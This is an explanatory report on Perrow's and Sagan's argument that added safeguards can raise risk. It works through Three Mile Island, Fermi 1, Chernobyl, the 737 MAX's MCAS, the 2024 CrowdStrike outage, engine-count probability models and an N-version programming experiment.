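# When added safeguards cause accidents: Perrow, Sagan and the limits of redundancy

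## What did Perrow and Sagan claim about added safeguards?

A safeguard is any device, rule, person or test added to a system to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a backup pump, alarm, relief valve, checklist or armed guard. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, both argued that adding a safeguard can make a system less safe, whereas most people who run dangerous systems assume that it helps or at worst changes nothing. Perrow argued that safeguards make a system more complex and that the added complexity can itself cause accidents. Sagan applied this argument to the handling of nuclear weapons and the guarding of nuclear sites, and he added reasons based on how people behave once they know a backup exists.

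Perrow developed the idea by studying a single accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He prepared a paper for the presidential commission that investigated it, published *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and opened his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the same case.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The plant's second reactor had two separate loops of water. The primary loop ran through the reactor core and carried heat to the steam generators, where water in the secondary loop boiled. The steam drove the turbine.

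Just after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. The President's Commission, in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, traced this to the machines that clean the feedwater, where water had probably leaked into the air lines that work the valves, as it had at least twice before. At first the plant responded as its designers intended. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Heat built up in the primary loop, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates that pressure. After eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and fission stopped.

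A reactor core keeps giving off heat after fission stops, at first about 6 percent of the earlier amount, and that heat must be removed. Three emergency feedwater pumps started up to do this, but no water got through because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps and may never have reopened them, though the President's Commission could not determine whether they had. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one, and no one noticed the other for eight minutes.

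Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have shut after thirteen seconds, had stuck open. Its panel light showed only that the electric power holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held.

The operators' next actions turned a leak into a meltdown. Two minutes in, the high pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, came on automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary loop. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal running. The operators instead judged by the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. At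 first it rose because more water was coming in than going out; later, steam forming around the core pushed water up into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a loop with no cushion of steam is hard to control and can be damaged. So, with about a hundred alarms going, they cut back one working safeguard to protect another, shutting off one injection pump and reducing the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

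The water level fell until much of the core was dry. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, that over half of the core melted. According to the NRC, the small amount of radioactivity released had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

Perrow counted four failures: the feedwater pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, Perrow wrote, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, apparently the light. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six failures, including human ones. The difference reflects a real disagreement. Perrow held that the operators did what they were trained to do, on readings that were correct but misleading. The President's Commission also blamed the training,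 but thought the crew should have recognized a leak from the falling pressure at a constant temperature. The drain pipe below the relief valve had reached 285°F, and the plant's own procedure treated 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The crew dismissed that reading because the valves there habitually leaked a little and the pipe always ran hot. This supports both views, since a better-trained crew might have caught the leak, but this one had learned from months of small leaks to ignore its best evidence.

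### Complexity, coupling and the "normal" accident

Perrow drew two properties from this case that systems have to differing degrees. *Interactive complexity* is how much the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unseen or hard to understand. At Three Mile Island, a damp air line, a maintenance tag and a sticky valve were unrelated until their effects combined within the same 15 seconds. *Tight coupling* is a lack of slack between parts, so that a disturbance in one spreads before anyone can step in. The plant's steam generators boiled dry in a minute and 45 seconds.

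A system can have one property without the other. Perrow's example of a tightly coupled but simple system is a dam. If part of it gives way, the rest may follow, but everyone can see what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can always stand in for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear weapons have both properties. In such systems, Perrow argued, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw, baffle the operators and spread. He called the result a *normal accident*, or system accident. He thought these accidents were rare, and far outnumbered by ordinary accidents in which a component simply breaks. He called them normal because the possibility is inherent in the system and no amount of care removes it, which is why he wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the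 systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

In his table of the two properties, Perrow notes that people can improvise a substitute when something fails in a loosely coupled system, but that designers have to build backups into a tightly coupled one beforehand because there is no time to improvise. If he is right, the systems that depend most on deliberate safeguards include those where a new part is most likely to interact badly with the old ones.

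### The ordinary case for a backup

The argument for redundancy, which Perrow attacked, is strong. *Redundancy* means having more than one way to do a task, so that the task still gets done if one fails. If a pump fails to start once in 10,000 uses, and a second pump of the same quality fails independently of it, the chance that both fail together is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. No manufacturer could build a single pump that reliable, but two ordinary pumps together are, at twice the price of one.

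Multiplying the two pumps' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. At Three Mile Island, both emergency feedwater lines were shut, quite possibly because of the same test.

The sum also covers only one of the two ways a safeguard can fail. A safeguard may fail to act when it is needed, like those feedwater lines, or it may act when it isn't needed, which is called *spurious action*. An Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* retells one of Perrow's examples, from the North Anna plant in Virginia. In 1980 a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker there and cut the power to the control rod mechanism. The reactor shut down safely but unnecessarily, which cost customers several hundred thousand dollars. The relief valve at Three Mile Island is partly an example of spurious action too, since it opened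 when it should have but stayed open after the need had passed.

Adding a backup usually makes a safety system less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to act on a false one, or the reverse. Suppose either of two smoke detectors can set off a sprinkler. The chance of missing a fire drops to the product of the two detectors' individual chances, but the number of false alarms roughly doubles. If both detectors must agree, false alarms nearly vanish, but the system misses a fire whenever either detector does. The first arrangement is clearly better if a false alarm only wets the carpet. The choice is much harder in a system where a sudden shutdown, an opened valve or a false warning is itself dangerous.

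### Perrow's claim

According to the publisher's summary of the enlarged edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999), the conventional approach of building in more warnings and safeguards fails because the complexity of the system makes failures inevitable. The summary adds that typical precautions, by increasing that complexity, "may help create new categories of accidents". This second claim is much stronger, because a precaution could fail to prevent some accidents without causing any.

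A new safeguard is a new part that can break. It needs power, maintenance, testing and some sign on the control panel that it is working, and each of these can also go wrong. It can also affect the existing parts. Adding one part to a system of ten creates ten new pairs of parts that could affect each other, and adding one to a system of a hundred creates a hundred. Most of these pairs never will, and a good designer keeps it that way, but somebody has to check them. Perrow argues that in a complex system nobody can check them all.

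Three Mile Island fits this reasoning well. The relief valve, its light, the test of the emergency pumps and the rule against filling the pressurizer were all meant for safety, and each contributed to the accident or to the confusion around it. But the accident also supports the case for safeguards. The President's Commission judged that it would have been a minor inconvenience to the company if the crew had left the injection pumps running or closed the backup valve behind the stuck relief valve. When somebody did close the backup valve, at 6:22 a.m., the leak stopped.

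The publisher's example is Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped to cause the 1986 meltdown. But Perrow himself denied that Chernobyl was truly a system accident and blamed large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. So a safeguard, or a test of one, can start a disaster without the subtle interactions that his theory describes. His claim about safeguards could be true without his claim that some accidents are inevitable, and vice versa. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, separated the two claims in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They found Perrow's basic argument about redundancy "very compelling" but rejected his pessimism, because they thought engineers had better ways than redundancy to make a system safe.

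### What Sagan added

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls. He judged that Perrow's theory fitted them better than its more optimistic rival, the high reliability school, whose members say that some hazardous organisations have very few accidents. Perrow said that Sagan had strengthened his theory in two ways. First, people in a risky organisation have limited attention and knowledge, so they miss or misread what is going on. Second, groups within the organisation have their own interests, which can lead them to train badly, learn little from accidents or draw the wrong lesson. Perrow also noted a 1996 paper in which Sagan argued that redundancies may do more harm than good.

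Sagan (2004) made the fullest statement of the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after officials responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by rushing to put more guards around American nuclear sites. He allowed that leaders have good political reasons to be seen acting after a disaster, but warned that adding guards, the simplest and most tempting response, could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He gave three mechanisms by which this could happen.

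A *common-mode error* is a single cause that disables several supposedly independent components at once. An added component can be that cause, as when an extra aircraft engine explodes and wrecks the others. An added guard can similarly disable a guard force by working for the attackers. If one recruit in a thousand would work for the attackers, a force of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including one, and a force of a hundred has a nearly 10 percent chance.

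*Social shirking* is taking less care because one expects somebody else to catch the problem. A guard who knows that a colleague will check the same badge at the next gate may only glance at it, and the colleague may do the same, trusting the first guard's check.

*Overcompensation* is running a system harder, or taking more risk with it, because a safeguard is in place. The gain in safety can disappear even if every component works perfectly and every guard stays alert, because managers respond to the safeguard by increasing speed or output.

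These mechanisms could operate, and Sagan claims in his title only that more forces "may" produce less security. How strongly each one operates is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from place to place. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later treated all three as hypotheses, and his simulation of a guard force supported two of them. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, answered the first directly. He accepted that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but pointed out that it can also staff a two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone at a post where one person could cause a catastrophe. Russian nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. Sagan's worry still applies where there is no such rule, but where there is one, a single traitor is no longer enough and the hundredth guard may well be worth having.

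### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on this subject often confuse three claims: that a safeguard failed to help, that it caused an accident, and that it raised the total risk. The emergency feedwater lines and the rule against filling the pressurizer show how much these claims differ.

To show that a safeguard failed to help, it is enough to show that it did not work on one occasion when people needed it, as happened with the emergency feedwater lines at Three Mile Island. Even so, the President's Commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, beyond adding to the operators' confusion. Such failures are common and are weak evidence against safeguards in general, just as deaths among people wearing seat belts are weak evidence against seat belts.

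An investigator who claims that a safeguard caused an accident has to argue that this particular accident would not have happened without it. One well-documented case is enough. The pressurizer rule meets this test because it led the operators to cut the injection, and the Commission thought there would have been no serious accident if they had left it on. The relief valve's light is a weaker candidate. Without the light, the crew might have looked for the leak, but they might also have missed it, as they missed the hot drain pipe.

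A safeguard raises the total risk only if the accidents it causes outweigh the ones it prevents, and one accident isn't enough to establish this. The pressurizer rule may have prevented burst pipes at dozens of reactors before it helped to melt one core. To find out, we would need accident rates from similar plants with and without the rule, or from the same plants before and after it, with other changes allowed for. Without those rates, we would need a model with a defensible number for every way the rule could help or hurt. The rates did not exist in 1979. The *Normal Accidents* review counts about 500 reactor-years of operating experience by then, apparently in the United States alone, and fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one at Three Mile Island. The reviewer nonetheless accepts that redundant subsystems make nuclear plants safer, and thinks that emergency core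 cooling is probably a net gain.

Perrow's case studies support the first two claims well. He and Sagan mostly used "may" when making the third, rightly, because case studies of accidents are poor evidence about total risk. Perrow made a similar criticism of official inquiries. He wrote that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody checks the plants that had A and B and no accident.

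## How can a safety device start an accident?

Safeguards have started accidents in several ways. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, part of a safeguard broke off and blocked the coolant. At Chernobyl, a test of one safeguard took the reactor far outside its normal conditions, and a second safeguard probably contributed to the explosion. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function acted on a false reading and had so much control over the aircraft that the pilots could not counteract it. In July 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed millions of computers because the product ran in the most privileged part of the system. How much blame the safeguard deserves in each case depends on what would have happened without it.

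### Fermi 1: a loose part

Fermi 1 was an early fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Its designers worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect underneath and form a critical mass, enough fuel in one place to restart the chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* describes their solution, six wedge-shaped metal guides below the core. In normal operation the guides helped steer the sodium upward, and in a meltdown they would spread out the falling fuel. To protect the guides themselves from the heat, the designers then added a second safeguard, a thin liner of zirconium, which has a high melting point. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates the liner to 1959, four years before the reactor first ran.

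A segment of the liner came loose and blocked the sodium flowing up from below. The operators had noticed odd temperatures and moved some fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), but they hadn't found the cause. The accident happened on 5 October 1966, while they were slowly raising the power. *エンリコ・フェルミ炉の燃料溶融事故と修復の概要* (田下, 1970), a review in the journal of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, reports that the operators saw that the control rods were further out than they should have been, several assemblies were too hot and the coolant system held traces of fission products. They shut the reactor down in an orderly way. Two assemblies had partly melted, about 40 percent of one and 25 percent of the other, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Later calculations and experiments suggested that the liner had cut off about 97 percent of their coolant.

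Accounts of the accident disagree about how much power the reactor was producing and whether it ran again. *Meltdown Proof* puts the power that day at 50 percent and Touran at about 30 percent, while GlobalSpec's *"On This Day" In Engineering History* calls it a full-power test. The Japanese review gives 31 megawatts of heat, about 15 percent of the 200 megawatts the licence allowed. This is the most specific figure and probably the best. If it is right, the low power was fortunate, since the same blockage at higher power would presumably have melted more fuel. Dulac and colleagues wrote that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but GlobalSpec says it restarted in 1970 and ran until 1972, when the core neared the end of its useful life. The Japanese review, published in 1970, covers the repair as well as the accident, which fits a restart much better than a permanent loss.

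Without the liner, nothing would have blocked those assemblies, and the fuel would almost certainly not have melted that day. The liner would have been useful only if a large part of the core had melted for some other reason and the bare guides would have failed without it. As far as the record shows, that never happened at Fermi 1, so the liner did more harm than good over the reactor's life. The designers couldn't have known this in 1959, but they could have asked what would happen if a piece broke off. Touran's lessons from the accident mostly address that kind of question, such as making coolant inlets hard to block and keeping anything that could come loose and block them out of the core.

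### Chernobyl: the test and the shutdown rods

The Chernobyl test concerned a gap in the plant's emergency power. If the plant lost its electricity supply, diesel generators would run the cooling pumps, but they took time to start. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* explains that the staff wanted to know whether the turbine, which would still be spinning, could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results, so the staff planned another for April 1986, when the fourth reactor was due to shut down for maintenance.

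To run the test at Chernobyl, the staff blocked the emergency core cooling system. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they wanted to keep it from activating when it wasn't needed. The system stayed blocked for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that blocking the system had no effect on the accident, but describes it as a sign of a poor attitude to safety.

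The state of the reactor mattered more. The crew had meant to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell and they could not get it back up, so they decided on the spot to go ahead at 200. By then the core was full of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and suppresses the reaction. To keep the reactor going, the crew had pulled out almost all the control rods. The plant's own history (Chernobyl NPP, 2015) puts the remaining margin at seven or eight rods, when the required minimum was 15. The operators thought the minimum was meant to keep the power evenly spread and didn't know that it also protected against an explosion.

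Because of the reactor's design, more steam in the cooling water sped up the reaction under those conditions, which made more steam. The design also meant that the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction. Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed that water aside, the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. The absorbing part followed slowly, because a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

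The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April. Four of the eight pumps were drawing power from the slowing turbine, so water flow fell and steam increased. At 1:23:39 someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. Four seconds later the power surged. The IAEA's advisers said that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor".

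The safeguard most directly involved in the explosion was the shutdown system, which nobody was testing. In 1986 the same advisers had criticized the crew for blocking an automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, and said this trip would have saved the reactor. They withdrew that claim in 1992. The trip would have sent the same rods into the same core a little earlier, and might have destroyed the reactor sooner.

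Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the slowing turbine had no bearing on the accident, because the coolant's density hardly changed and the power did not rise during the rundown. The IAEA's advisers thought the slowing pumps had caused at least some of the initial rise in power. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but even if he was right about the pumps, the crew kept the reactor running in such a dangerous state because of the test. Without it, they would probably have shut the unit down for maintenance and there would have been no accident that night.

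The Chernobyl accident could well have happened on another night. The IAEA's advisers listed other events that could have triggered the same accident or a similar one, including a pump failure and a burst fuel channel. Operators at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, and the chief designer had told the other plants about it and promised changes that he never made. The test therefore explains why the accident happened when it did, but the reactor's design made an explosion possible. Even rods without the fault might not have saved the reactor, because the crew had withdrawn them so far that they would have been slow to take effect.

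Tests can also start accidents, because the people running them often switch off protection, feed in artificial conditions or push a system into states it doesn't normally reach. Test data in the American missile warning system and safety tests of AI systems have raised the same problem.

### The 737 MAX: a false reading with control of the tail

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model had and mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, when the nose was unusually high, for instance near a stall, the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, describes in its review of the aircraft. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column feel heavier.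 It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

MCAS relied on one sensor for the wing's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could counter this with a trim switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer further, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

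Boeing's MCAS safety system helped cause two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. A repairer had wrongly calibrated the plane's replacement sensor. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor. The Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) adds that they also blamed training and maintenance.

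Boeing had counted on the pilots to catch a false activation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA and nine foreign regulators, sets out the reasoning. Boeing assumed pilots would notice the problem in one second and respond in three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it only about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which pilots could easily handle. The panel found no study to support the four-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong, and research on airline pilots had found much slower reactions. The calculation also assumed a single activation, but a faulty sensor could trigger many.

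Sources disagree on whether MCAS was a safeguard. Boeing's *737 MAX software updates* defines it as a flight control law that improves handling, but the press often called it an anti-stall system, as in the news report *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*. The panel found some support for the press's description and could not rule out that MCAS worked as a stall protection system. Boeing first designed it for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The distinction matters because regulators' guidance does not accept a system for identifying stalls that a single failure can trigger by mistake.

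The FAA's later tests support Boeing on this point. The aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS, although the aircraft as a whole would not have met them without it, because the control column was too light. But the rule about the feel of the column is meant to prevent accidents, so MCAS was a safeguard in the broad sense. It was not a very important one, since Boeing's own safety analysis classed the loss of MCAS as a minor failure and allowed it a probability of up to one in a thousand. The 346 deaths resulted from MCAS activating when it should not have.

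Without MCAS, the bad sensors would still have confused both crews with false warnings, but nothing would have repeatedly driven the nose down, and both aircraft would probably have landed. The FAA could not have certified the aircraft without MCAS or some substitute, so a fairer comparison is with the version it approved in 2020. That version compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, acts only once each time the angle rises, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. One broken sensor now disables MCAS instead of setting it off, which is clearly the right way to fail for a function whose loss hardly matters.

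### CrowdStrike: a fault in a privileged place

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see every program that starts and block malicious ones. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault in the kernel can stop the whole machine. The kernel part of Falcon also loads very early during startup, so that malware can't get in first.

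On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new rules for detecting attacks, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code that supplied the data provided only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field, which matched any value, so the program never tried to read the missing item. One of the July rules required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read memory outside the list, and crashed the machine.

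Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Some were at hospitals and airlines, and many crashed again at every restart, probably because Falcon loads so early in startup. It took until 29 July to get about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon back online.

CrowdStrike had several layers of checking. It tested the new rule type during development, stress-tested it, ran each new file through a validator and had already sent out several files of this type without trouble. But the tests and the earlier files all used the wildcard, and the validator checked files as if the program would receive 21 items. The layers therefore missed much the same problem, and the earlier successes were no evidence about the 21st field. The company also sent the file to its customers without trying it on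 a small group first, a step that would probably have confined the damage to that group.

CrowdStrike hurried because these files are meant for responding quickly to a new kind of attack, without changing the program itself, and a gradual release makes the last customers wait for protection. It has since adopted gradual releases anyway and lets customers choose when to take an update. That seems right for most updates, though it will leave some customers exposed for longer when a really fast attack arrives.

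Without the July file, those machines would have kept running. It is much harder to say whether they would have been better off without Falcon, because the attacks it had stopped were less visible than the outage. CrowdStrike also could not simply have moved the program out of the kernel. The company says that Windows does not yet support a robust security product without kernel access. It has an interest in saying so, but there is a real trade-off, because the access that lets the program block an attack also lets its mistakes crash the machine.

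### Accidents on ordinary days

None of these accidents happened during the kind of emergency the safeguard was for. Nothing had melted at Fermi 1 before the liner came loose. Chernobyl had not lost its power supply, neither 737 was close to a stall when MCAS first acted, and the computers crashed while handling routine messages from Windows. A safeguard may be useful on only a few days, or never, but its parts and sensors can fail on any day it is installed. Engineers can easily overlook this when they judge a safeguard by imagining the emergency.

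The causes were also easier to foresee than we would expect from Perrow's theory. Someone could have foreseen that a metal liner might come loose, that a single sensor might fail, or that software given 20 inputs might fail when it tried to read a 21st. At Chernobyl, someone had noticed the fault in the control rods three years before the explosion.

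## When does one more safeguard raise the total risk?

An extra aircraft engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also explode and bring the aircraft down. It raises the total risk if it causes more crashes than it prevents.

### How many engines?

In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how regulators judge complex machines, Downer (2009) imagines a very unreliable aircraft engine. It has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can stay in the air on one working engine, and the engines fail independently.

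Call the chance of failure p, the share of failures that destroy the aircraft c, and the number of engines n. The flight is safe if no engine explodes and at least one keeps running. The chance that none explodes is (1 − pc)^n. That includes the flights on which every engine quietly stops, which have a chance of (p(1 − c))^n, so we have to subtract them:

chance of disaster = 1 − [(1 − pc)^n − (p(1 − c))^n]

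Sagan had used the same example in a 2004 passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures make the other engines fail too. For comparison, this report combines his 40 percent with Downer's failure rate in the last column below.

| Engines | No failure destroys the aircraft (c = 0) | One in ten does (c = 0.1) | Four in ten do (c = 0.4) |
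|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

If engines never exploded, each extra one would cut the risk tenfold. With Downer's numbers, two engines are the best choice and four are clearly worse. With Sagan's 40 percent, three engines are worse than one.

By the formula, a second engine helps whenever fewer than half of all failures are destructive, however often engines fail. A third engine must meet a much stricter condition. It saves the roughly p² of flights on which both of the others would have stopped without exploding, but it explodes on roughly pc of flights. So it helps only if c is smaller than about p. For Downer's engine the exact limit is about 8 percent. If an engine failed once in 10,000 flights, a third would help only if no more than about one failure in 10,000 were destructive. More reliable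 engines therefore weaken the case for having more than two, because the chance of losing two at once falls faster than the chance of losing one.

### Boeing's two engines

Boeing put two engines on its 777, although many other long-range aircraft had three or more. According to Sagan, Boeing had calculated that two would give a lower risk of a serious accident, given the reliability of modern engines. Downer says that Boeing used very different probabilities from his own. Two engines are also cheaper than four, so Boeing had a commercial reason to like this answer, but the reasoning holds if its failure rates were about right.

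Exponent, an engineering consultancy, notes that regulators now let twin-engine aircraft fly as much as four hours from the nearest emergency airfield, because engines have become far more reliable. But Downer reports that airlines flying twins over wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, so that one careless mechanic can't disable both.

Twin-engine aircraft have sometimes lost both engines to a cause that would have stopped four. In 1983 a Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in flight after someone confused kilograms with pounds and loaded less than half of what it needed. In 2001 an Airbus A330 bound for Lisbon leaked fuel until both engines stopped, and the crew glided it to a landing in the Azores. Extra engines can also damage each other. *Two Out, Same Side* (Lacagnina, 2019) describes a case in which debris from one engine's failure knocked out another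 on the same side, which can't happen on an aircraft with only one engine per side.

The 1989 crash of a British Midland 737 at Kegworth in England counts against twin-engine aircraft, because a third engine would probably have saved the plane. One engine failed, and the pilots shut down the healthy one. The vibration gauges correctly showed which engine had failed, but, as Downer notes, such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

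The record is consistent with Boeing's calculation but doesn't prove it. The newer twins have had better engines and stricter maintenance than many earlier three- and four-engine aircraft, so the number of engines can't explain all of their safety. A fair test would compare accident rates for twins and for three- and four-engine aircraft of the same generation under the same rules.

### Cascades and shared causes

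The engine model includes explosions but otherwise assumes that engines fail independently. Their failures are often related, and it matters how. Yellman (2006), replying to an earlier article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, evidently Sagan's, argued that it had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He used the service record of airliner engines to distinguish cascades, in which one component's failure causes another's, from common-external-cause failures, in which something outside disables both.

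The failure on United Airlines flight 232 was a cascade. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded in flight. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own backup pumps and fluid reserves, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. The industry considered the loss of all three nearly impossible, so nobody had trained the crew for it. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and saved some of the people on board. In the online discussion *Are Two Engine 757 & 767 Jets Dangerous?*, Falke (1997) wrote that the DC-10's three sets of hydraulic lines ran right next to each other, and that this would not be acceptable in a twin-engine jet built for long flights over water.

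On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash clogged the engines of a British Airways 747 at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, and all four stopped within minutes. The aircraft glided out of the ash cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed safely at Jakarta. Inside the cloud, four engines were no better than one because the ash was a common external cause of failure that affected them all.

On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, the software in its guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle, and the computer shut down. The backup computer was identical and failed for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up after 39 seconds, with four satellites aboard. An identical backup is useful if a chip burns out, but it is almost useless against a design mistake.

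Through a cascade, an extra component can raise the total risk by starting an accident that would not otherwise have happened, whereas a shared cause only makes the component less useful than it appeared. The two pumps in the earlier example each fail to start once in 10,000 uses. Suppose one failure in ten, a fraction engineers call the *beta factor*, has a cause that also disables the other pump. Both pumps then fail together about once in 100,000 uses, which is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but still a tenth as often as a single pump fails. A third pump exposed to the same causes would barely lower that rate.

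Shared causes of failure raise the risk indirectly when people act on a risk estimate that assumes safeguards fail independently. Before 1982, for example, airlines taught pilots that if the instruments showed all four engines failing, the instruments were probably wrong.

The usual remedy is to make the backups different from each other. Airlines, for example, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer accepts that different designs are safer than identical ones, but experiments show less improvement than full independence would bring. Backups designed to be different may still share a weakness their designers didn't think of. Two quite different engines, both built to survive a four-pound bird, would both be at risk of failing if they hit a twenty-pound swan.

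### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Independent backups ought to be easiest to get in software. A program doesn't wear out, so most of its failures come from mistakes in writing it, and different people might be expected to make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all on each input and uses the majority answer. Some advocates thought each program could then be less reliable than one used alone would have to be, and one suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

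In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the mistakes were independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or got any of 241 results wrong.

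Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of these programs. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. The same faults appeared at both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of this kind of system shared several with others. Knight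 and Leveson thought that people may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

They were careful not to claim that the method is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to work out how much voting would have helped. On average, three programs taking a majority vote failed 19 times less often than a single program. That is a large improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. One bad program caused about half of all the failures, and without it the improvement from voting fell to 11-fold.

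The bigger problem is that nobody could have predicted the figure of 19. Littlewood and colleagues examined another experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor faults, in which the gain ranged from about 2 times to about 64 times, depending on which sensors had failed. In the 1986 data, voting tended to help more as the programs got better, but in this experiment it tended to help less.

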